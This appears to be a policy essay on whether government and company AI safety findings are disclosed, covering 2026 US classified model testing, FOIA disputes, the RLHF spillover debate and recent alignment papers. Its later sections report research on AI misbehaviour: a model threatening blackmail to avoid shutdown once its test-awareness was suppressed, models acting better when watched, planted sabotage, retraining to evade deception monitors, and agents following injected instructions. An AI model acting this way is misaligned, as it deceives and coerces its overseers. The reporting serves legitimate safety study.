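The board's power to make a partial disclosure would be more useful. The board could advise everyone to restart AI code checkers every four hours, without mentioning the training step. Developers could follow this advice the same day, and doing so would protect even models that the program had never tested. A clever attacker might guess the fault from the advice, but anyone with one of the open-weight models could find it by experiment anyway.

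Re-examination would need to happen after specific events, such as an outside paper describing the same behavior or an accident that the behavior might explain, rather than every year. Because one AI finding might concern hundreds of models, the annual figures would also need to include estimates of how many systems had the fault and how many developers had dealt with it.

The fault might exist only in the program's secret model, perhaps because no other model could work for six hours without stopping. There would then be no outside vendor to notify, and disclosure would not immediately protect anyone, so the board might reasonably vote to wait. But a company could train a similar model a few months later and release it with the same fault before the board's next annual review.

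## US government AI testing in 2026

In June 2026 the US government began building a classified process for testing the most capable AI models and told its civilian testing unit to stop publishing reports on them. The tests mostly measured the hacking skill of private companies' models, so they were not alignment research by a state AI program. But officials had to decide how much outsiders should learn from government tests of frontier models, and a state program would face the same decision about its own tests.

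### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things:

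- **A classified benchmarking process.** It measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
- **A voluntary framework for developers.** A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

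The order provides one way for results to leave the classified process. The agencies are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This wording covers more than the company that built the model, so an official could tell university researchers that a model had hidden its actions during a hacking test. But the order does not specify who decides what is appropriate, how soon they must decide, or whether the researchers need clearances. It also creates no legal rights, so a researcher could not sue to obtain an assessment.

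The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, so a company can decline to take part. But the government had other ways to pressure companies. It forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. A company deciding whether to volunteer would presumably take that into account.

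The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that participants may have to answer probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Collecting those details in federal systems could attract spies and hackers. The government would then hold private companies' secrets about their models' capabilities as well as its own test results, which gives it a legitimate reason to keep some of the process confidential.

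### The halt to public reports

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests companies' models before release and used to publish some of its assessments. In September 2025, for example, it reported that AI agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Anyone choosing a model for an agent could use that result, and it did not reveal how the models were trained.

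The week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. The sources said CAISI was still testing models internally and working with other agencies. Hindustan Times also ran the article, under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together, but she did not explain the halt.

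The reported reason suggested that the pause was temporary. The White House said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, but the center had not resumed publishing by November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Officials may have thought that implementing the order included running the first reviews. Without an end date or a public written instruction, outsiders could not tell whether the pause had become permanent.

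Some of NIST's work continued despite the halt. In July the institute announced a new platform for evaluating models on data their developers had not seen (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which averaged about 50 percent accuracy and usually answered questions even when they identified possible harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

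Scale published results but kept the questions private so that models could not train on them. The NSA could withhold the questions in its hacking tests for the same reason, but that reason does not justify withholding the scores, since a model cannot learn the answers from a score.

### A framework that most companies could not read

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many people had expected to read it. An official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

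People briefed on the framework described parts of it to reporters the next day. It excluded open models and covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limited staff access and detailed logs of who used it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

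Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commented on a draft, asking the government not to interfere with A/B tests, and that the White House agreed. In these tests, a developer tries different versions of a product on different users. Smaller developers had less influence. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies had been in the briefing room, and some smaller and open-source labs feared that the rules would entrench closed models by giving them a government seal of approval (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

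Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about its restrictions on access to AI models. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Both bodies of secrecy law recommend this arrangement for documents that contain a few secrets.

CBS News reported in September that the government also had no duty to publish the results of a review, and that neither it nor the companies had to say which models had been reviewed. The public learned from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had submitted its Astra model. He called the process "productive".

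### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were participating and what legal authority the framework had. On 1 September, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury Departments to enforce the request, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

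The science office released 132 pages within two weeks, with nearly all of the text blacked out. Marcus found little in the pages except that two senior science and technology officials had taken part in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents naming trusted partners, the framework's legal basis, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director said in a letter of 30 October that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part.

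The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the entries:

- The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government claims exemptions for classified information, for information that another statute protects, and for privileged internal communications.
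- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, discusses legal authority. The government claims only the exemption for privileged communications.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before release. The government says it compiled these names from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence, and it claims exemptions for classified, statutorily protected and commercial information.

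Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. The exemption for internal communications normally protects the debate before a decision more than the decision itself, so it looks weaker for a finished framework than for the May draft. However, the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a document.

### From October to December

The White House took closer control of the center during the autumn. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent director.

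Cairncross lost his job in November to Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. A person familiar with the change said Cairncross had lacked the credentials for the role, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. There was no sign that his departure would restart the reports.

Congress was considering laws that would give the center or the NSA firmer authority. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would establish the center in law with $20 million a year, twice its current budget. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee in July that the center could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require NSA review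 of certain models. Reviews would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Mandatory review would give the government more information about models, but outsiders would learn more only if the law also required publication.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, among many other subjects. A committee could demand the framework or ask the center's staff about their unpublished assessments. As of the start of December, the government did not appear to have released the framework or let the center resume its reports.

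### Which parts are classified

Officials used several kinds of secrecy in 2026, and each would need a different remedy.

| Information | Status on the public evidence |
|---|---|
| The NSA's benchmarking process | Classified under the June order |
| The threshold for a covered model | Classified, according to Axios |
| The center's own assessments | Published until June, then withheld on officials' instructions |
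| The framework | An official implied in August that it was unclassified; the government claimed in October that it was classified |
| The names of trusted partners | The government claims that they are both classified and commercially confidential |
| The May draft of an executive order | Withheld as privileged, with no claim that it is classified |
| Results of each review | No duty to publish them, whether classified or not |

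Of the work described here, the center's assessments come closest to safety findings, and there is no public record of a decision to classify them. If officials simply told the staff not to publish, there may be no classification for anyone to challenge, as with the revised reactor accident study that the Atomic Energy Commission left in its files in the 1960s. A new official could quickly reverse such an instruction.

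The framework's classification status is harder to explain. The exemption for classified information covers only properly classified documents. In their letter, officials said that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which is close to the "exceptionally grave damage" that defines Top Secret. But the White House had discussed the framework with companies in August, when one of its officials spoke of it as unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, the companies may have sent only people with clearances, or someone may have classified the document later.

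Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify documents after receiving a Freedom of Information Act request for them, but the agency must consider each document individually, and the agency head, a deputy or the senior official for classification must take part in the decision or direct it. Protect Democracy filed its request four days after the official's remark, so the date the framework was classified could matter in court.

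### The case for secrecy

The best argument for the government's approach is that publishing its tests and results could help hackers. A benchmark for advanced cyber capability might contain unpatched software flaws or reveal techniques the NSA uses. A list of which models had passed which tests would also help attackers choose a model. A Semafor columnist argued that the main purpose of the reviews was to give the government a head start on new capabilities, and that it would want to keep both offensive and defensive uses private anyway. The order covers only cybersecurity, so classifying its tests is much easier to justify than classifying all research on how models behave.

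Companies might also refuse to hand over an unreleased model unless they trusted the government to keep its details confidential, and because the order is voluntary, officials cannot compel them to share it. The order requires protection for intellectual property, and the names of trusted partners come from customer lists, which companies ordinarily keep secret. The 2024 agreements that gave CAISI early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency either, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so CAISI's earlier openness depended on goodwill.

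Officials also had administrative reasons for the move. One told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the center's leaders should be closer to the White House, according to Reuters. Others think the move could bring the center more prominence and money. When Trump signed the order, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models, since doing so would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, though he found the NSA's criteria for choosing models too vague (both in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*).

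These reasons support keeping the hacking tests, the models' details and the customer lists secret, but they do not explain why the public cannot read seven pages of rules with any sensitive passages removed, or why the center stopped reporting on models already on sale.

Semafor also suggested that the government has little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. That may well be true, but outside criticism matters more when testing methods are immature. Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. If the classified benchmark has the same weakness, outside specialists can't point it out.

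### The case against it

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argues that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. This argument applies most directly to the framework, which tells companies what the government expects of them. Several proposals would make the thresholds for such reviews public.

Protect Democracy fears the government will favor some companies over others. Allen writes that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products, and that this administration has already retaliated against AI companies. The first claim overstates the order, which bars mandatory licensing. But the restrictions on Anthropic show why a company might not feel free to ignore a "voluntary" request, and outsiders cannot check whether the government treats companies alike without seeing its criteria or results.

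The five senators argued that secrecy could harm American competitiveness. If customers think an opaque government process might suddenly cut off an American model, they may switch to Chinese open-weight models. Nobody has shown that many customers have done so. But the government's main reason for protecting AI secrets is to stay ahead of China, so even a modest effect would weaken the case for secrecy.

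Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. It could push aside alignment for the same reason. Suppose an NSA tester notices that a model behaves better when it believes it is being watched. The tester would record this only as a distraction from measuring the model's hacking ability, and the record would stay within a classified process. The "as appropriate" clause would permit sharing the observation, but no one at the NSA would be responsible for asking whether alignment researchers needed it.

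### How the UK institute kept publishing

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work and kept publishing during 2026. It says it keeps the details of its tests confidential so that developers cannot tailor models to them, and publishes some of its results after removing sensitive security and commercial information. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 systems without naming the model behind each result. For example, the institute reported that testers needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

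That comparison shows that safeguards improved and still failed. It does not identify the company whose safeguard took seven hours to defeat, and a rival developer cannot copy that safeguard from the report. This is roughly what the institute gives up by not naming companies. The report provides a public record of trends, but customers cannot use it to choose a safer product.

Some of the institute's findings also reach the public through the companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may still have found some, since companies decide what to print and its findings may have been classified. This route needs no government publication, because testers tell the developer about a fault and the developer describes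 it along with the repair. However, the developer can leave out an embarrassing fault.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the American center because the UK institute has more than three times the staff and a budget about six times as large according to Transformer, or eight times according to the Associated Press. Still, a small unit can publish a short report, as CAISI did before June. Closeness to the intelligence services does not seem to prevent publication either, since the UK institute's interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ.

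An agreement between the American and British governments lets their AI institutes share research and tests. If the British institute publishes a flaw in an American model, keeping the same finding secret in the United States will have done little to delay its disclosure. But the British institute depends on American companies for early access to their models, and it would probably have no access to a model owned by a US government program.

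### The red-teaming study that NIST never published

NIST had withheld AI test results before 2026, under a different president. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, organized an exercise in which a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The targets included Meta's open-weight Llama model and a product for blocking attacks on AI. The participants found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data or helping with cyberattacks.

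The exercise used NIST's own list of risks from generative AI, and the participants also concluded that some of its categories were too poorly defined to use in practice. Companies that relied on this guidance would have wanted to know that.

NIST finished a report near the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it. In August 2025 Wired described the report and quoted people involved, who said NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One source said publishing had already become very difficult under Biden. The sources were anonymous, so their account of the motive is less certain than the fact that NIST did not publish the report.

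No secrecy law barred publication of the NIST study. Many participants came from outside government and could talk about what they had done, which is probably why a journalist could reconstruct the exercise about ten months later. Cleared staff in a secret program could not legally have discussed their work publicly. Letting uncleared researchers take part in some of a program's tests would therefore make the results harder to suppress.

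### A nuclear classifier built from secret knowledge

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, released a useful safeguard without revealing the secrets behind it. Their project began in April 2024, when the agency started testing whether Anthropic's model Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Testers ran a version of Claude in a Top Secret computing environment because such tests can involve Restricted Data.

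Anthropic then wanted a classifier that would spot dangerous conversations among its ordinary users. The engineers who would build it could not see the classified results, so the two organizations worked roughly like this:

1. The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of indicators that separate weapons work from harmless talk about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list controlled but unclassified, so that engineers without clearances could use it.
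2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that reads a conversation and labels it.
3. The company generated several hundred artificial prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, and compared the classifier's labels with the correct ones.
4. It revised the classifier, then began using it on some of Claude's real traffic.

Anthropic published the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of about 96 percent. Those figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous. Nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so false alarms matter much more in practice than in the test. If the test included 75 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. Anthropic later found false alarms among real users when news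 from the Middle East prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons.

In terms of the four layers used earlier for weapon locks, Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed, how well it performed and the principle behind it. Anthropic did not publish the list of indicators, the details of the classifier or the results of the Top Secret tests. It planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The work took about 16 months from the first tests to publication, much less time than any route through formal declassification.

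Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Wired that the tests might have shown very little. If Claude had never trained on sensitive nuclear material, its failure to help build a bomb could reflect missing knowledge rather than thorough testing. A classifier built from those tests might miss what a more knowledgeable model could reveal. Anthropic replied that it builds safeguards ahead of future risks. Nobody without access to the tests can settle this disagreement, because the published accuracy depends on test prompts from the same list of indicators.

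A government AI program could use the same method for some alignment findings. Its staff could study deception in a secret model, write an unclassified list of warning signs, and let outside researchers build monitors from it. The method suits signs visible in what a model writes or does, such as claiming to have read a file it never opened. It would be much harder to use for signs that appear only inside the secret model's network, since outsiders couldn't look for them there.

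## Alignment techniques that also make systems more capable

The list of warning signs that Anthropic's nuclear classifier relied on would not have helped anyone build a better AI model. Training methods are harder to release, because one that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, which would help a rival catch up. This is the main technical reason to keep alignment research secret, and the best-known example is a technique that OpenAI described in detail in 2022.

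### Training on human feedback

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text from the internet. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
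2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained another network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. The model answered about 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The difference between two numbers determines the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

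P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a contractor will choose A is about 88 percent. If the contractors keep choosing B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Once the predictions are good enough, the reward model can score any number of new answers without a person reading them.

The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. On tasks where answers were supposed to use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases and GPT-3 in 41 percent.

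The contractors rated how well the models did what people wanted, and the small model had probably not caught up with the large one in knowledge. InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They removed most of it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the last step. Still, by the contractors' ratings, the technique was worth more than a hundredfold increase in size to a company that wanted to sell an assistant. The paper explained the three steps and gave the dataset sizes, so a competent rival could copy the technique.

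### The dispute over whether it sped up AI

OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way, eight months after the paper. Some people who worried about AI then asked whether safety researchers had helped to start a race. Paul Christiano, who worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended it the following January. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, gives three main reasons:

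- Researchers need to solve the basic problems before they can study harder ones. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also train a model on expensive human judgments.
- The technique made little difference to the pace of AI. Imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and somebody would soon have used human feedback anyway. Christiano's "wild" guess was that all his work at OpenAI, including early language models, brought powerful AI forward by a few days.
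- Holding it back would have gained less time than it seemed. People would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster, and the most useful safety work needs systems that are close to being dangerous.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, replied that ChatGPT had advanced AI development about as much as $10 billion of investment. He thought human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that other differences mattered much more. He said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it easy for more people to try, and the public had not realized how far AI had come since GPT-3. He thought training it on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

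After some argument about how to count investment, Christiano and Habryka gave estimates of ChatGPT's effect on AGI timelines that were not very far apart, though neither could measure it. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later, and Habryka guessed eight to 16. Habryka credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his figures imply that the technique sped up AGI by at least four to eight weeks.

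The evidence about the technique was also poor. OpenAI had trained one model by imitating its most highly rated answers and a later one with a reward model. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, but the company might have changed other things too. Habryka pointed to the hostile behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed Microsoft had trained without this kind of human feedback. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

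Another critic, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that Christiano's work either achieved nothing, because others would have developed the technique anyway, or sped up dangerous capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. He is right, but if a year's head start was valuable for safety research, it was also valuable to competing companies. He also conceded that most of the follow-up techniques had not worked on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected some to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need, so safety researchers could have waited. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

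Habryka's estimate depends on how investors and competitors reacted to a product, ChatGPT, which reportedly had 100 million users two months after its launch. A secret program that published the method but kept the model hidden would cause much less excitement, although a rival government's researchers would presumably read the paper closely.

### Bostrom on openness about safety and capability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, concludes that sharing safety techniques appears to be "unambiguously good", as long as it leads to little openness in other parts of AI development. He is more worried about publishing algorithms and source code, because that would narrow the gap between competitors.

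A close race is dangerous in two ways. Suppose an AI system is finished except for six months of work to make it controllable. A developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one with a month's lead must skip it or fall behind. The safe version of a system might also run a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, so only a developer with a comfortable lead could use it without falling behind.

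Bostrom also explains why outsiders might help more with safety than with capability. A developer soon finds out if its system cannot write a working program, but gets less objective feedback about whether the system is safe, so it can more easily be wrong about safety for a long time. He thinks disclosing what a system can do, without explaining how, helps society prepare but might also encourage competitors to hurry.

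Bostrom's conclusion depends mostly on his exception for spillover, and InstructGPT falls within that exception. InstructGPT was a safety technique, and competitors learned from its publication how to build a better product. His two examples both assume that safety takes time or reduces performance, but rivals will adopt a safety technique without persuasion if it improves their product. A technique that makes a model slower gives them no advantage, so a program could publish it with little risk, but a careless rival would probably ignore it. A program therefore often has the most reason to keep secret the techniques that would spread most easily.

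Widespread adoption of a method also means that many developers' systems may all share its flaws, a drawback that Bostrom notes for open development in general.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on who benefits from publication

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics replied that openness helps defenders, an argument they had taken from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine when that is true. They consider:

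- whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge without the publication;
- whether they could understand and use it;
- how many more people would work on a defense;
- whether an effective defense exists, and how easily it would spread.

A company can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to every computer automatically. Nobody can send out a similar repair when fraudsters use AI to imitate a chief executive's voice, because they exploit people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the general benefits of science, so this is not a complete case for secrecy.

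A publication probably gives the most help to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but would not have discovered it themselves. Who these people are depends on what the researchers release. A new idea is most useful to strong teams that narrowly missed it. Code is most useful to weaker teams, since strong ones can write their own from the paper. Trained weights are most useful to people who cannot afford the computing power to train a model.

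Knowledge meant for defense can also help attackers. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced Grover, a model that could both write and detect fake news, and reported that the articles that got past Grover's own detector were harder to catch. A company under pressure to release a model could similarly misuse a published deception monitor by retraining the model until the monitor stopped flagging it, which might not make the model any more honest.

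Shevlane and Dafoe write about deliberate misuse, but suggest that their framework could also cover accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. In alignment research, the careless user and the defender may be the same company. A rival laboratory that copies a training method becomes a stronger competitor but also less likely to lose control of its models. Officials would therefore have to estimate both effects for each likely reader, and the net effect of sharing the method could be positive even with a reader they distrust.

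The two frameworks treat Christiano's argument about inevitability differently. Bostrom thinks early openness does little harm if the information would have spread anyway before the race reached its final stage. Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore the claim that another group will soon publish the same result, since everyone could use that claim to justify publishing everything. They think researchers should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. They do consider the chance that attackers will discover the knowledge themselves. If a state program were far ahead of everyone, other groups would rarely be about to publish the same result, so its officials would mostly need to know how soon a rival could make the same discovery.

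### What recent safety papers disclosed

Work published in 2025 and 2026 includes examples of all five kinds of safety finding. Most of the examples here come from Anthropic, which has commercial secrets to protect, so they are a fair guide to what a program could release without revealing how to build its model.

In 2026 Anthropic assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It admitted that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe, and that it could not identify a single root cause. It suspected that biased reasoning was less common in later models because it had updated the training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. A rival would need the environments themselves to copy that improvement. The company also described a new test, a hacking exercise whose setup contains a deliberate mistake that leaves no solution within the permitted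 systems. Other developers could build a similar exercise from that description alone.

Petri is an open-source tool, released in 2025, in which one AI system invents a situation and talks to the model under test for several turns. Another AI system then scores the worst behavior in the conversation. Petri reveals nothing about how the model was trained, and because it invents new situations, a model cannot simply memorize the answers. But a developer can still train a model to score well on Petri, which makes the score weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

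In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found, for each word, the pattern of activity inside Claude that makes it more likely to use that word later. They can use these patterns to list the words that are active as Claude reads a text, including words it never writes.

Anthropic's summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did, but patterns for the words "fake" and "fictional" were active inside it before it wrote anything. When the researchers switched off patterns like these, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behavior may therefore have depended partly on recognizing the test, which matters to anyone who relies on such tests.

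Anthropic released code for the method and a demonstration on open-weight models, but not Claude's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5. Hugging Face's *J-Space* does support the method by reproducing a small example on an open model. Outsiders also influenced the report before Anthropic published it on 6 July. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) recount several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June, when the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

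The capability risk seems small. The researchers found that without these patterns, Claude could still speak fluently but almost entirely lost the ability to reason in several steps. A rival might study the patterns to improve a model's reasoning, but would still have to work out how.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents at a time proposed methods and tested them on open-weight models with two to seven billion parameters. The best methods worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

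InstructGPT became more useful as it became safer, but these models did not clearly do so. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers had meant to reject methods that damaged capability, but their samples were so small that only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points failed the check. Methods like these would give a rival little commercial advantage, so they would be good candidates for publication.

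The study also gives some evidence of the value of published research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods followed a technique that other researchers had published in 2023. The agents achieved about 21 percent of the possible improvement without a review of earlier research and 29 percent with one. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be partly luck.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 percent on Petri, against 72 percent for the released model. The agents were trying to raise that score, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues did not publish Anthropic's production training or the early version of the model, but Anthropic wrote in a summary that the solution was roughly 15,000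 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, a reader can multiply 2,400 by 15,000 and conclude that Anthropic uses about 36 million. A security reviewer could easily miss a disclosure like this because the sentence is meant as praise for the new method.

The software that runs the agents, which Anthropic made public, may be the release most useful to a competitor. A developer could replace the safety tests with programming tests and have the agents work on capability. With *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already released an agent in March that repairs safety failures automatically, so other groups could build such tools too. A state program should still decide separately whether to release a finding and whether to release the research tools that produced it.

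In October 2025 Anthropic published a report, similar to a safety case, arguing that its deployed models posed very little risk of sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the argument at Anthropic's request. Removing details damages a safety case more than it damages a test, because each step in the case depends on earlier ones. If a developer cited Sonnet 4.5's refusal to blackmail anyone but left out the experiment with the word patterns, readers would think the argument was stronger than it was.

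### Reproducing a finding on an open-weight model

A program can often publish a safety finding without revealing its capability secrets by reproducing the finding in an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Its staff would describe the behavior without mentioning how they trained their own model, look for it in the open-weight model, and publish that experiment with its code and data. Outsiders could then check every step, which they could not do even with a detailed paper about a secret model. The work of Chen and colleagues on small models already takes this form.

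Even when the approach works, it gives rivals some information. Those who know where the authors work may guess that the program's own model behaves the same way, and they will learn which problems the program considers important. This is still much less than the model's training data would reveal.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also puts the lag at a few months. But these estimates compare open models only with those that companies have announced. If a secret program were 12 months ahead of the companies, a failure it found that depended on general capability would appear in the companies' models 12 months later and in an open-weight model after about 16. If the program waited to reproduce the failure in an open-weight model, its warning would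 come about four months after the companies needed it.

Some failures may take even longer to reproduce. A model that can work for only an hour cannot show a fault that appears after three days, and one that plans badly may be unable to hide anything for long. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no tests because they are new in the most capable models or seemed too minor in weaker ones. Remedies can also depend on model size. Christiano found that his follow-up techniques needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. A remedy that fails on an open-weight model may therefore still work on the program's model. Success in the 4.7-fold test is encouraging, but the gap between a two-billion-parameter model and a secret frontier model would be far larger.

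When a failure does not appear naturally, researchers can train an open-weight model to show it. Anthropic used a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code, and found words such as "secretly" and "fraud" active inside it even when its answers looked normal. Outsiders could use a model like this to compare detection methods. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Critics of Christiano's post also argued that the most realistic examples would need the same sources of capability as a dangerous system, so creating them would advance capabilities.

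### One finding in five versions

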